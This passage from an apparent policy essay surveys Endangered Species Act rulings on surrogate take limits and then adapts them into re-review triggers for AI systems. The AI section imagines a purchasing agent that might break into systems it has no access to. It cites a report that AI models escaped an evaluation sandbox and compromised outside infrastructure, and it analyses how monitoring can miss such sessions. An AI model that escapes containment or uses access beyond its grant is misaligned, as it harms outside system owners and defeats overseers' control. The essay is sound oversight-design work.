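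They were equally critical of the only measure the statement offered for reducing harm to the owls, which was to "[p]rovide appropriate amounts" of suitable habitat. They could find no meaning in the sentence, and observed that neither the agencies nor the loggers could "magically" provide habitat.

### The three conditions in the 2015 rule

The wildlife agencies eventually wrote the courts' requirements into their own regulations. Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Interagency Cooperation* (2015), a joint rule with the National Marine Fisheries Service, a wildlife agency may use a surrogate if its biological opinion or incidental take statement:

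1. describes the causal link between the surrogate and take of the protected species;
2. describes why it is not practical to express the expected take, or to monitor it, in terms of individual animals;
3. sets a clear standard for determining when the project has exceeded the permitted take.

The agencies' handbook gives examples of surrogates with a causal link, such as the number of burrows a project affects or a measured loss of food, plant cover or water quality. A surrogate can also be another species. If protected mussels are too scarce to survey, biologists can survey the common mussels that live alongside them and infer what is happening to the rare ones. This works only if both kinds respond to the project in much the same way, so the agency must explain the link.

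The 2015 rule's practicality condition is a little broader than the test in *Allen*, which asked whether the Service could obtain a number. The rule also lets the agency use a surrogate when it can predict a number but nobody could check it in the field. This is sensible because a limit of 40 fish can't work as a trigger if the river carries away the bodies before anyone can count them.

The agencies also repeated an argument from 1986 that area is sometimes the better measure, because losing habitat may harm some species more than losing a certain number of individuals. Even if this is right, it doesn't satisfy the condition by itself, because an agency that measures habitat instead must still explain why it can't practically count or monitor the animals.

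The requirement of a clear standard would have excluded the Arizona condition about ecological improvement. It might not have excluded the Oregon limit of "all spotted owls" on 22,227 acres, which is clear but could never trigger a review.

### Can the limit be as large as the project?

The agencies addressed this problem with an invented example. In it, the Army Corps of Engineers is about to issue a permit to fill a quarter of an acre of wetland for a road crossing. The wetland consists of three vernal pools, which hold water for only part of the year, and the threatened vernal pool fairy shrimp lives in all of them. The fill will probably kill every shrimp.

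A single pool may contain thousands of shrimp and their eggs, so a limit on individual shrimp would be impractical. The agencies would instead limit the area of habitat that the builders may fill. The causal link is direct, because filling a pool kills the shrimp in it. The standard is also clear, because the builders may fill no more than three pools, covering a quarter of an acre.

This limit matches the project exactly, so builders who follow the plan will fill three pools without exceeding it. The agencies acknowledged that *Allen* "could be read to suggest" that such a limit is unlawful, but argued that monitoring during the work solves the problem. If the builders discover a fourth pool, or the fill spreads beyond a quarter of an acre, the Corps must reinitiate consultation while the project can still be changed.

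For the shrimp, checking the area is enough. The assessors have already assumed that everything in the three pools will die, so the harm can exceed their assumption only if the builders fill more habitat. The fourth pool shows that the limit can expose a mistake in the original assessment, even if the builders have done nothing wrong.

The same answer would not have worked for the owls. Equal areas of forest may contain very different numbers of owls, so the loggers could have stayed within their 22,227 acres while harming twice as many owls as expected. Monitoring the acreage would have shown only that they were following the plan. A coextensive limit is therefore much easier to defend when the assessment assumes the worst that the approved activity could do. If the harm can grow while the activity stays the same size, someone has to monitor the harm itself or find a surrogate that grows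 with it.

The agencies themselves raised another objection elsewhere in the 2015 document. They had considered basing triggers for large federal programmes, such as forest management plans, on each programme's own restrictions, but decided against it partly because a review would begin only if an agency departed from its own programme, and the regulations already require a review when a project changes in a way that matters. Both points apply to the quarter-acre of fill. The agencies could reply that programme restrictions are often vague, while anyone can measure a quarter of an acre, and that the existing rule on project changes would not cover the discovery of a fourth pool. That reply defends the vernal-pool limit, but not coextensive limits in general.

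Courts also have less reason to accept the agencies' answer than they did in 2015, when judges generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges must now decide for themselves what the Act requires.

### Who has to ask for the new review?

Since 1986 the regulations had required either the agency responsible for the project or the wildlife agency to request reinitiation, a new review, when one of the grounds applied. In 2024 the wildlife agencies removed their own duty to ask, leaving it only with the agency that had a project to protect. Environmental groups challenged the change, and on 30 March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it unlawful in *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of the Interior*.

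The wildlife agencies had argued that they cannot force another agency to consult them, and that some courts had misread the old text as saying they could. The judge agreed that they lack this power but saw no reason it should stop them from asking for consultation. If the text was confusing, they could have clarified it. They had given no adequate reason for abolishing the duty, so their decision was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision without a reasoned basis.

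Now that the duty has been restored, the agency that receives the monitoring reports must also say so when they show a problem, but it still can't compel a review. If the responsible agency refuses, the only pressure left is the risk of losing the safe harbour or being sued.

The same order rejected three provisions from 2019 that affected what goes into a biological opinion:

- Under one, the wildlife agencies could count an effect only if it was "reasonably certain to occur". The Act asks what is likely, which courts have taken to mean more likely than not, and the judge held that the stricter wording made the agencies ignore good evidence.
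- Another let them give credit for protective measures without any binding plan to carry them out.
- The last recognised damage to critical habitat only if it reduced the value of the habitat "as a whole", which could have allowed a project to destroy it piece by piece.

The order's introduction counts four unlawful provisions but then vacates "the three invalidated regulatory provisions". *Endangered Species Act Evolving* (Ibrahim, 2026), an overview from the law firm Nossaman, lists all four as vacated and explains that the earlier versions apply until the agencies issue new rules. The 2015 conditions for surrogates were not part of the case.

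The earlier versions may not apply for long. In November 2025 the wildlife agencies proposed new consultation rules, and they told the court they expected to submit final versions by 31 October 2026. According to Ibrahim, the proposal includes the provisions that the judge struck down. The change the agencies could defend most easily would be to remove their duty to request a review again. The judge found no such duty in the Act and objected only to the lack of a good explanation, so a better explanation might be enough. The order found the 2019 provisions contrary to the text of the Act, so a judge would have to read the Act differently to accept them.

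### Habitat surrogates without the definition of "harm"

For decades the regulations defined "harm" to include significant damage to habitat that actually kills or injures protected animals, for example by leaving them unable to feed or breed. The Supreme Court upheld this definition in 1995. In July 2026 the wildlife agencies withdrew it in *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (Federal Register, 2026), effective 14 September. They now read the ban as covering only acts "directed immediately and intentionally against a particular animal".

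The new rule removes the definition of "harm" from two other parts of the regulations and leaves the conditions for surrogates in place, but those conditions may apply much less often. Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA “Harm” Definition* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that habitat damage will no longer be enough to support an incidental take statement. A project that harms animals only by damaging their habitat may therefore need no statement, in which case it would have no limit to exceed.

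Whether a project still needs a limit probably depends largely on whether habitat loss causes the harm or habitat is only used to measure it. Spotted owls suffer when they lose the forest where they nest and feed, so under the new reading a logging project like the one in Oregon might need no limit for that kind of harm. The fill itself kills the fairy shrimp, so if the agencies still regard burying them as take, they can still use the area of the pools as a surrogate for a count.

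Even that is uncertain, because a road builder doesn't bury shrimp intentionally. The agencies' account of the new reading is hard to reconcile with a system for permitting accidental harm. But they still cite a fishing boat that inadvertently catches an endangered fish while pursuing another species as an example of take that needs a permit. They intend to examine each situation separately. The definition of "harass", which covers some disturbance of feeding and breeding, also remains in effect for now.

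Commenters warned that the change would weaken a critical tool for monitoring and limiting harm. The agencies replied that they could not impose the permit system on activities outside the ban just because it would help them monitor those activities. Federal agencies must still consult on threats to a species' survival and to its critical habitat, and the other grounds for reinitiating that consultation remain. But projects that harm only habitat would no longer face a fixed limit or lose protection for exceeding it.

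Approvals issued before the new rule's effective date stay in force, and the agencies won't reassess them in light of the rule. The agencies say reopening settled permits would be slow and disruptive for speculative gains. Beveridge & Diamond notes that permit holders might ask for amendments and that the rule has no transition process for consultations already under way.

According to the National Law Review's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026), species that the Fish and Wildlife Service lists as threatened after 20 August 2026 no longer automatically receive most protections, including the ban on take. The Service must write a separate rule for each species and has no deadline for doing so. A new listing could therefore reopen a project's review without leading to any limit on take.

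Courts may overturn the withdrawal of the "harm" definition. The National Law Review's *Habitat Modification is No Longer Prohibited "Take" Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) reports three lawsuits filed on the day of publication, two by environmental groups and one by two Native American tribes. The California Attorney General's Office has posted another complaint. The main dispute is over what the Supreme Court decided in 1995. The agencies say the Court held only that the old definition was permissible, which would leave them free to choose another, while opponents argue that it had already interpreted the Act itself. If the opponents win, habitat damage that kills or injures animals will again count as take, and agencies will again need surrogates to limit it.

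## Which non-numeric triggers have courts accepted, and which have they struck down?

Courts readily accept that a wildlife agency may use a surrogate to limit harm, but they have struck down many such limits. The usual faults are a vague word for quantity, an unexplained boundary, and no method for deciding what caused the harm. In a case about desert tortoises, a court upheld a trigger that left more to judgment, partly because reaching it would not have ended anyone's safe harbour.

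### A "small percent" of the mussels

The Atlantic Coast Pipeline was planned to carry natural gas 600 miles from West Virginia to Virginia and North Carolina. In October 2017 the Fish and Wildlife Service issued an incidental take statement limiting the project's harm to six species. Only one of the limits was a number. Environmental groups challenged the other five, and in 2018 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck them all down.

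The exception was the Roanoke logperch, a five-inch river fish, and the Service needed very little information to produce its number. A 2017 survey had found 12 logperch in one stream, and because surveys detect only about one in ten, the Service estimated that there were 120. A 2012 survey of another stream had found one fish, so the Service estimated ten there. It assumed ten more in each of two streams without recent surveys, for a total of 150. The crossings themselves would occupy 3.3% of the affected habitat, so the Service allowed the builders to kill or injure 3.3% of the fish, or five, and to harm or harass the other 145 with sediment.

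Nobody challenged this limit, although it was based on 13 fish. It covers every logperch the Service believed was there, much as the Oregon statement covered "all spotted owls". But a later count can prove 150 wrong, which isn't possible with "all".

The court tested the other limits against the three conditions for a surrogate:

| Animal | Disputed limit | Link explained? | Count shown to be impractical? | Clear standard? |
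|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clubshell, a mussel | Kill a "small percent" and harm or harass the "majority" of those in 585 metres of creek | No | No | No |
| Rusty patched bumble bee | Kill "1 colony" and harm or harass a "small percent" of one colony's queens, in 7.3 hectares | Yes | No | No |
| Madison Cave isopod, a crustacean | Kill a "small percent" in 11.2 acres and harm or harass "all" in 896.7 acres | No | Yes | No |
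| Indiana bat | Take a "small percent" in each of four types of habitat | No | No | No |
| Northern long-eared bat | Harm or harass a "small percent" in 0.4 acres | Yes | No | No |

All five failed on clarity because of the words "small percent". The latest survey had counted 19 clubshells, so the builders could kill one if a small percent meant 5%, or four if it meant 20%. The Service and the pipeline company also disagreed about what the limits were. The company argued that the area was the real limit and the percentages only described the expected effect, while the Service seemed to treat both as limits. The judges took this disagreement as further evidence that the limits were vague.

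The limit for the bumble bee was unclear even though it included a number. The Service had calculated that the affected land probably contained one colony, so it permitted the loss of one. But there might have been several colonies, and nobody who found dead bees could tell whether they came from the same colony. The court accepted the link between the bees and the 7.3 hectares, but objected that the Service hadn't used the 7.3 hectares as the limit. A limit on the area disturbed would have been much easier to apply.

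### Boundaries that nobody explained

The clubshells lived in Hackers Creek in West Virginia. The Service's limit covered 585 metres of the creek, from 130 metres downstream of a bridge to 455 metres upstream, but the Service never explained why the limit stopped there. The pipeline would put sediment into the water upstream of the bridge, so the sediment would flow through the whole creek.

For the Indiana bat, the Service knew that construction would clear about 3,275 acres of forest where the bats could live in summer but surveys had not found them. It set the limit at half that area without explaining why, and did the same with another type of habitat. The builders would therefore have exceeded the limit by doing what the Service had approved, which is the reverse of the mistake with the spotted owls.

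The precise acreages made the limit look clearer than it was. The company's lawyers put the limit at 4,448 acres in one part of their brief, but elsewhere they listed areas totaling only 2,721 acres.

### When may an agency say that it cannot count?

An agency doesn't have to prove that counting is impossible. The Service's handbook recognises that deaths are hard to detect when a species is small, ranges widely, lives in caves or rarely leaves a body to find. Seasonal changes in population can also hide losses. The Service has suggested that the cost of monitoring, if high relative to the project, may also be a reason not to count deaths.

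The Service gave such reasons for all five animals, but the court accepted them only for the isopod, which is half an inch long and lives in underground water. For the others, the Service's own record weakened its case. It had estimated 425 Indiana bats in Virginia and 1,076 in West Virginia that same year, and had set limits of 7, 10 and 19 bats for earlier projects. It had also set a limit of 18 clubshells for a bridge. For the pipeline, it required the clubshells in the 585 metres to be collected and stored before construction, which would be possible only if someone could find them.

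The Service also argued that it lacked up-to-date surveys. That excuse had already failed in the spotted owl case, and the judges called it "circular and unavailing". They also rejected the claim that 90 days had been too short. The law allows the agencies to extend a consultation to 150 days on their own, and for longer if the applicant agrees. In a later ruling on the same pipeline, the court found that the Service had deliberately avoided bee surveys to "fast-track" the approval.

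The court may have relied too heavily on old counts. Finding living mussels in a survey doesn't show that anyone could count the ones that suffocate during construction, and the 2015 rule also allows a surrogate when the harm itself is impractical to monitor. The 2014 survey found 19 clubshells, and crews clearing the creek before construction in May and July 2018 collected 68. The crews searched a different area with a different amount of effort, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any limit based on the survey. The logperch calculation is a better model for handling a poor count, because the Service estimated how many fish the surveyors had missed and corrected for it.

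### 11.2 acres instead of 1,974

The consultation resumed on 23 August 2018, and the Service issued a new statement 19 days later. The Fourth Circuit struck down that statement too, in 2019. The new limits no longer used "small percent", so the main question became whether the surrogates tracked the harm.

The Service had found that construction would affect 1,974 acres of land above possible isopod habitat. It now limited the damage to the 11.2 acres at Cochran's Cave that the builders would dig up, "because that is the area that [the Service] can actually measure and monitor". It also argued that digging there would cause the harm to isopods up to half a mile away, so a limit on the digging would also cover that harm. This is a reasonable way to choose a surrogate, because if one activity causes all the harm, limiting it may be easier than looking for its effects underground.

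However, the argument covered only 896.7 acres around the cave. The Service gave two reasons for expecting no harm in the other 1,077:

- The builders would take protective measures. But the Service's own opinion said that these could not keep all the sediment out of the water or prevent all shifts in the rock.
- The groundwater was about 20 feet down, and the builders would dig only six to eight feet. The judges found this implausible, because the Service also expected the same kind of work to break up rock hundreds of acres away. They saw no reason why the damage would stop 12 feet below the trench.

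The land that the Service had left out also had sinkholes that could carry sediment to the isopods. That would not have triggered a review as long as the builders kept to their 11.2 acres at the cave. When two surrogates both track the harm, it is reasonable to choose the one that is easier to measure, but ease of measurement is not evidence that a surrogate tracks the harm.

The Indiana bat now had two limits, and exceeding either would reopen the review. The first was a count of two bats, which nobody challenged. The second was an area of habitat, in which the Service no longer counted 3,275 acres of unoccupied summer forest. It reasoned that clearing this forest would not harm any bats because surveys had found none there. Yet in 2017, when most of those surveys were already complete, it had predicted that clearing this forest would cause most of the harm. Bats avoid crossing open land,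 so pregnant females would have to fly further and might give birth to smaller pups.

The judges accepted that an agency may change its mind, but this one had not explained why it did. The limit of two bats did not solve the problem, because the Service itself had said that it was difficult to measure the harm by counting individual animals. Combining a count with a surrogate can be a good precaution, since one may detect harm that the other misses. Here the surrogate left out the land where the count was most likely to miss harm, because nobody would find a pup that died because its mother was weak or had too little milk.

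### Deciding what emptied the middens

A limit can have a sensible surrogate and an exact level, and still leave officials free to decide whether anyone has exceeded it. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Moore* (2024), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona explained that a limit for Mount Graham had this problem. The Mount Graham red squirrel lives only on that mountain, and about 109 remained in 2020. The Forest Service wanted to renew permits for 14 summer cabins and a camp for up to 120 people in the squirrels' forest.

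The squirrels are hard to count because they live in trees, range widely and spend much of the year under snow. Each depends on a midden, a store of cones and fungi at the centre of its territory, and biologists have used middens to estimate the population since 1987. The Fish and Wildlife Service therefore used active middens as its surrogate. It already expected noise and people to disturb every squirrel in the two areas, so the limit had to detect something worse than disturbance. The permit holders would exceed it if:

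- someone found a squirrel injured or killed, and the harm was attributable to the permits; or
- two autumn surveys in a row found no active middens.

The Service chose two surveys because empty middens in one autumn might reflect normal changes in the population. If they stayed empty for a second year, the two agencies would "work together to determine" whether the permits or something else had driven the squirrels away.

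The magistrate judge did not object to using middens or to waiting two years. But the statements did not explain how the agencies would determine the cause, and she held that this left them too much discretion. A wildfire in 2017 had burned about 78% of the squirrels' habitat, and drought, insects and a competing squirrel threatened the rest, so an official who preferred not to blame the cabins could always have blamed something else. The government's lawyers proposed some criteria in court, but the statements did not contain them. The lawyers also pointed out that opponents could sue later if the agencies failed to reopen the review. She replied that a clear standard now could prevent the harm that would prompt such a lawsuit.

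In the final order in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Moore* (D. Ariz., 29 August 2024), the district judge agreed with her about the limits and told the Service to write a clear standard, leaving the existing statements in force in the meantime. He rejected her separate finding that the Service had wrongly assumed the squirrels near the camp were used to people. She had believed the camp had been closed since 2017, but it had hosted some campers in 2019, and the plaintiffs had never properly raised the point.

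The agencies could have agreed in advance to use their annual census to determine the cause. If middens across the mountain emptied at about the same rate, they would blame fire or drought. If only those near the cabins and camp emptied, they would blame the permits. The test could be wrong, because a fire can burn only one slope, but an outsider could check the result.

The ruling did not rely on two other weaknesses. Only three middens were active at each of the two sites, and the Service expected to find each area empty before it acted, so no squirrels would have been left there to protect by the time the limit was reached. The limit of one dead or injured squirrel may be the more lenient of the two in practice, despite sounding strict. It depended on someone noticing the animal, although the Service had chosen middens because squirrels are so hard to observe. The Ninth Circuit had required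 in 2010 that the Service set "triggers that can be monitored".

### Detailed limits can fail too

*Center for Biological Diversity v. Moore* is a separate case about cattle grazing on about 1.5 million acres, or 90%, of the Coronado National Forest. On 18 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona held that the Service's limits for the Sonora chub, a small stream fish, and the Chiricahua leopard frog did not meet the Act's requirements. The limits were far more detailed than "small percent", but their wording still left much room for argument.

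For construction and maintenance work, the chub's limit was 20 dead or dying fish of any species, seen near the work or within about 600 yards downstream, up to three hours after the work ended. If this happened more than once a year in the same management area, the work had to stop and the review had to reopen. Counting every species makes the limit easier to apply, because the observer doesn't have to identify a small, well-camouflaged fish. It also means that a few dead chub could go unnoticed among other dead fish if the total stayed below 20.

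For grazing itself, the statement used other surrogates, including maintenance of the fences that keep cattle out of the fish's habitat. The statement treated take as exceeded if inspections and repairs did not happen "within two weeks of observation". The two weeks begin only when someone observes a broken fence, and the grazing plan warned that regular inspections might not take place during periods of high illegal traffic near the border. A fence could therefore stay broken for months without anyone exceeding this limit, even though the plan aimed to have no fence out of order for more than two weeks.

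Another surrogate was the amount of vegetation the cattle ate. They reached the limit if they ate more than the pasture's authorised amount in two out of three monitoring checks. The Service claimed a "linear relationship" between grazing's effects on the habitat and harm to the fish, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona noted that the Service gave no measurements specific to the chub or its habitat. Vegetation is a plausible surrogate because cattle that strip a bank can make the stream warmer and shallower. But a pasture-wide average might stay within the limit while cattle concentrated on the banks, where the fish need the cover.

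The frog's limit concerned the quality of its ponds. The Service would treat it as exceeded if one waterbody or 10% of them, whichever was greater, failed any of several conditions for two years in a row. Some conditions were exact, requiring salinity below five parts per thousand and a pH of at least 5.6. Others called for suitable vegetation or for pollutants to be "absent or minimally present". The 10% also depended on a list of ponds that were "currently or previously occupied" and "reliably wetted", and people could disagree about which ponds belonged on it. Four ponds would have to fail if the list had 40, but only two if it had 20.

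The frog's statement also required the effects to be "directly attributable to livestock grazing or livestock management". As with the squirrels, someone would have to separate the effects of the permitted activity from those of everything else that can dry up or pollute a pond. Whoever decides the cause after seeing the results can also decide whether the limit applies, even if it specifies an exact pH.

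### Why the tortoise trigger survived

The Ninth Circuit was much less demanding in *Defenders of Wildlife v. Zinke* (2017), where a Nevada solar project threatened to separate groups of desert tortoises. In an opinion by Judge Smith, the court upheld a trigger that relied on a future scientific survey, even though officials would decide whether the project had caused any change.

The project, Silver State South, would stand in a corridor between an existing solar plant and the Lucy Gray Mountains. Tortoises used the corridor to move through the Ivanpah Valley, breed with other groups and replace animals that died. After the Fish and Wildlife Service criticised the early layouts, the developer reduced the site from 3,881 to 2,427 acres, which left a corridor between 1.39 and 2 miles wide. The Service concluded that the project was unlikely to threaten the species, but admitted that it did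 not know whether the narrower corridor would make the tortoise population unstable.

The developer agreed to pay for a monitoring study to find out. Scientists would measure the population and its genetics at several plots, then repeat the measurements and compare the results over time and between plots. A change that reached "the level of significance (alpha = 0.05)" would probably indicate a change in the population's stability. If the change was related to the solar project, the Bureau of Land Management, which had approved it, would have to return to the Service for a new review.

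Alpha is the rate of false alarms that a statistical test allows. With an alpha of 0.05, a test will report a change about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. This makes the vague question of whether the tortoises are doing worse precise enough that two scientists with the same data and method should answer it the same way.

Defenders of Wildlife, the conservation group that sued, argued that the trigger was still too vague because it did not explain how to decide whether a change was "related" to the project. A similar objection later succeeded in the squirrel case, but the Ninth Circuit rejected this one for two reasons.

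The main reason was that the tortoise trigger relied on new information about a project's effects, which is a separate ground for a new review from exceeding a limit on take. New information reopens the review but, unlike exceeding a take limit, doesn't end the safe harbour. Judge Smith held that the requirement of a clear standard applies to the trigger that ends the safe harbour, and declined to extend it to new information. Neither the Act nor the regulations require an agency to define in advance what will count as "new", so the Bureau did more than the law required when it described the survey.

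The court also found the trigger clear enough. The study would establish a baseline and compare plots, so it had a method for telling whether the solar project was responsible, whereas the agencies in the squirrel case had promised only to discuss the cause. Because the court gave both reasons, it is hard to know whether the same wording would have survived as a limit on take.

It would have had serious gaps, because a significance level limits false alarms but doesn't set how large a change matters or how likely the study is to detect one. A serious decline might not reach significance if there were few tortoises to measure, while a trivial change could reach it in a very large study. Running more tests also raises the risk of a false alarm. If scientists ran 20 independent tests at this level and nothing had changed, there would be about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A complete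 trigger would also specify the size of the change, the number of plots and the chance of detecting a real decline.

The Service thought it would have time to act because tortoises have long generations. The decline itself may be slow, but long generations could also delay the evidence of it. Genetic differences between separated groups build up over generations, so a survey might show no significant change for years after the corridor had stopped working.

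There is a good argument for treating the two kinds of trigger differently. Someone who could be prosecuted for crossing a line should be able to see where it is, whereas a review takes time and may find nothing wrong. An agency also can't list every surprise in advance, and a strict definition of "new information" could exclude the most important discovery. But a clear standard matters even without the threat of penalties. In the spotted owl case, the Ninth Circuit wanted a limit that would actually reopen the review, and a vague trigger can fail to do that.

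In the Arizona grazing dispute, for example, the environmental groups sent the agencies photographs in February 2022 that they believed showed excessive take, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona. Their experts had also surveyed the habitat and reported damage from cattle. The agencies reviewed this evidence and declined to reopen the consultation. No one had set a written standard beforehand for what such evidence had to show, so the groups had to ask a court to decide, and it ruled four and a half years later.

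## What would make a non-numeric limit adequate for AI?

A non-numeric limit on an AI system is adequate if it would reopen the approval in time, on evidence that people outside the company could check. Endangered-species law suggests six tests for whether a limit would do that:

1. The drafters explain why they cannot practically state the limit as a number.
2. They explain how the surrogate relates causally to the harm.
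3. The operator and an outsider can both tell when the system has exceeded the limit.
4. The system can exceed the limit while there is still time to act.
5. The monitoring in place would detect this.
6. A stated consequence follows.

The tests on justification, causation and clarity restate the wildlife agencies' 2015 conditions for surrogates. The timing test comes from the spotted owl case, and the monitoring test comes from the Ninth Circuit's demand for "triggers that can be monitored". The consequences test comes from the duty to reinitiate consultation immediately.

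No published work appears to apply these rules to AI, so the six tests are a new argument by analogy. Writers on AI have borrowed from other parts of environmental law. *FactSheets* (2018), which proposes that suppliers publish standard descriptions of their AI services, points to the environmental impact statements that US law requires before large construction projects. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2024) draws on the law behind those statements, the National Environmental Policy Act, and notes critics' complaint that the Act lacks follow-up monitoring. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) come closer, recommending an approach from environmental policy in which officials keep monitoring and adjust their decisions as they learn.

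But a promise to keep learning doesn't specify which discovery would reopen a particular approval. In *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, Schultz and Nie (2012) describe how some US land agencies used this approach, known as adaptive management, to claim more flexibility. Schultz and Nie recommend triggers to hold the agencies to their commitments.

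AI evaluators have reached similar conclusions without drawing on wildlife law. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) say a capability threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure, correspond strongly to the threat, and be easy to resolve, meaning that experts who see the results should agree on whether the model has crossed it. A phrase like "high-school level" can be good enough if an expert can tell what it means. They call ease of resolution crucial because arguments over wording do much less damage when people are designing the test than when they are assessing the results.

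Their advice is about designing evaluations, so it doesn't cover what should happen if a system crosses the threshold after approval. *Adaptive Management and NEPA* (Glicksman and Page, 2022), which reviews court cases about US land agencies, recommends monitoring that can show whether a triggering event has occurred, and responses tied to specific triggers.

### Three triggers that fail

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that small businesses use to buy supplies. The agent searches the web, logs in to suppliers' sites with passwords the customer has entered for the task, and places orders. The assessors worried that it might get into systems nobody had given it access to, perhaps after a site had refused an order. They saw no sign of this in their tests, so they approved the agent on the assumption that it wouldn't happen. They now need a re-review trigger in case that assumption is wrong.

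The worry is realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

The assessors' first draft reads:

> This approval allows for all misuse associated with the deployment. The company will request a new assessment if misuse exceeds this amount.

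This draft repeats the mistake of permitting harm to "all spotted owls". Whether the agent breaks into ten systems or ten thousand, the break-ins all count as misuse associated with the deployment, so they can never exceed the limit, and the draft fails the test on timing.

A coextensive limit could work for a more restricted agent. If the agent could spend no more than $500 a month, at five named suppliers, the assessors could approve it even if they assumed it would waste every dollar. This limit would resemble the limit of three vernal pools, because the harm could grow only if the agent exceeded it. The assessors could not assume a comparable worst case for an agent with access to the whole internet.

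The second draft reads:

> The company will request a new assessment if safety does not improve.

It fails the test on clarity, as the Arizona condition about ecological improvement did. Suppose that after three months the agent places fewer wrong orders but tries more passwords. The company and a critic could disagree about whether safety has improved, and the clause gives no way to decide between them. The clause also has no starting point or date. The assessors could make it clearer by comparing the number of refused logins each month with the month before, but then they would have to show that refused logins, which also rise when customers mistype their passwords, are related to break-ins.

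The third draft looks like the strictest:

> The company will request a new assessment after any unauthorised action.

The word "unauthorised" is too vague. The agent may order blue folders when the black ones are out of stock, or accept a website's terms without asking. If those actions count, the company will be under permanent review. Its staff will soon start ignoring such actions, and an outsider won't be able to tell which ones they still count. A definition could solve this, but the clause would still fail the monitoring test if staff read only a small share of the agent's sessions.

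### How likely is anyone to notice?

Some invented figures illustrate the problem. Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 goes wrong, that the staff read a random 5% of sessions, and that they recognise 60% of the bad sessions they read. The chance that any given session both goes wrong and gets caught is:

> 1/10,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.000003

The chance of at least one detection in *N* sessions is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.000003)^*N*. This is about 26% for 100,000 sessions, of which about ten will have gone wrong, and about 95% for a million sessions, of which about a hundred will have gone wrong. Because the staff catch only 3% of bad sessions, a trigger that applies to "any" unauthorised action would, on average, take effect only after about 33 bad sessions.

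The company would also learn little if the staff reported no bad sessions, because they would have about a 74% chance of reporting none even if ten in every 100,000 sessions were bad.

The company can improve these odds by choosing which sessions to read, for example those in which a site refused a login, or by having software read all of them:

| Sessions read | Chance of at least one detection in 100,000 sessions | Average number of bad sessions up to the first detection |
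|---|---|---|
| A random 5% | 26% | 33 |
| A chosen 5% that includes half of the bad sessions | 95% | 3.3 |
| All of them | 99.8% | 1.7 |

All three rows assume that readers recognise 60% of the bad sessions they see. Reading every session also produces more false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions, staff would have to check about 100 false flags for every six real ones.

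A trigger based on statistical tests has a similar difficulty, because repeated tests can raise false alarms. Suppose the company tests monthly whether break-in attempts have increased, using the 0.05 level from the tortoise study. If nothing changes all year and the twelve tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Gekker and colleagues warn that an evaluation that is too strict may lose people's trust by the time a real risk appears.

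One remedy is to wait for a second alarm. Advocates for the West's *Conservation Group Comments on GRSG Plan Changes* (2025) describes a federal warning system for the greater sage-grouse, a bird of the American West. The milder population trigger goes off when the population declines two years in a row, and the stronger one when it declines in two years out of three or three out of four. If the company required two monthly alarms in a row, the yearly chance of a false alarm would fall to about 2.6%.

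Waiting for a second alarm delays the re-review. If the monthly test had an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, the chance of two alarms in the first two months would be only 64%. That delay may be acceptable for a bird that people count once a year, but an agent that handles 100,000 sessions a month could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

### A trigger that passes

The next draft uses login attempts as a surrogate for break-ins:

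> The agent may log in to outside systems only with passwords or keys that the customer has entered for that task. A gateway outside the agent's control will check every login attempt, and refuse and record any that uses another password or key. Within four hours of such a record, the outside auditor named in this approval will check it and, if it is genuine, declare the trigger met. The company will then block all logins by the agent within one hour and will not restore them until the assessors complete a new assessment. Once a month, the auditor will send 30 disguised forbidden logins through the gateway. If the gateway misses any, the company will block all logins until it repairs the gateway.

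This draft has all six parts of a trigger. The thing observed is the agent's login attempts, and the level is one attempt with a password or key that the customer didn't supply. The gateway monitors the attempts, the auditor decides, the company blocks logins, and the assessors start a new assessment. Each step before the new assessment has a deadline in hours.

It also passes the six tests, though not equally well:

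- Justification: the company can't count break-ins, because the owners of the other systems may never notice or report them. The assessors can explain this in the assessment itself. Like a limit on training compute, the level of one login is still a non-numeric limit on the harm.
- Causation: an intruder usually needs a password or key to get into someone else's account. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to concentrate on critical bottlenecks like this. However, an agent that exploits a software flaw may not need to log in at all, and this trigger would miss it.
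- Clarity: the company and the auditor compare the same record with the same list of passwords and keys.
- Timing: the gateway refuses the login, so the attempt can serve as a warning before the agent has entered anything.
- Monitoring: the gateway checks every login, and the monthly exercise shows whether it works. If it missed 10% of forbidden logins, it would catch all 30 only about 4% of the time. But the auditor can disguise logins only in ways that the auditor has thought of.
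- Consequence: the agent can still search and compare prices, so the restriction is one that the company can carry out without switching off the product.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon's policy a score of zero on one criterion because its target for keeping its models secure was "only qualitative", and asked for "precise quantitative indications for when it is reached". Precision matters because people need to know when a company has reached its target, but a limit can be precise without measuring the harm. For example, "one login with a password the customer did not supply" is easier to apply than many percentages. xAI's limit on lying also shows that an exact percentage can have little to do with the danger.

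### Should every trigger end permission?

The login trigger misses break-ins that exploit software flaws, as well as anything else that the drafters failed to imagine. One way to cover these is to add a broad trigger with a milder consequence:

> If anyone provides credible evidence that the agent has harmed, or tried to enter, an outside system in a way the assessment did not consider, the auditor will decide within seven days whether to reopen the assessment and will publish the reasons.

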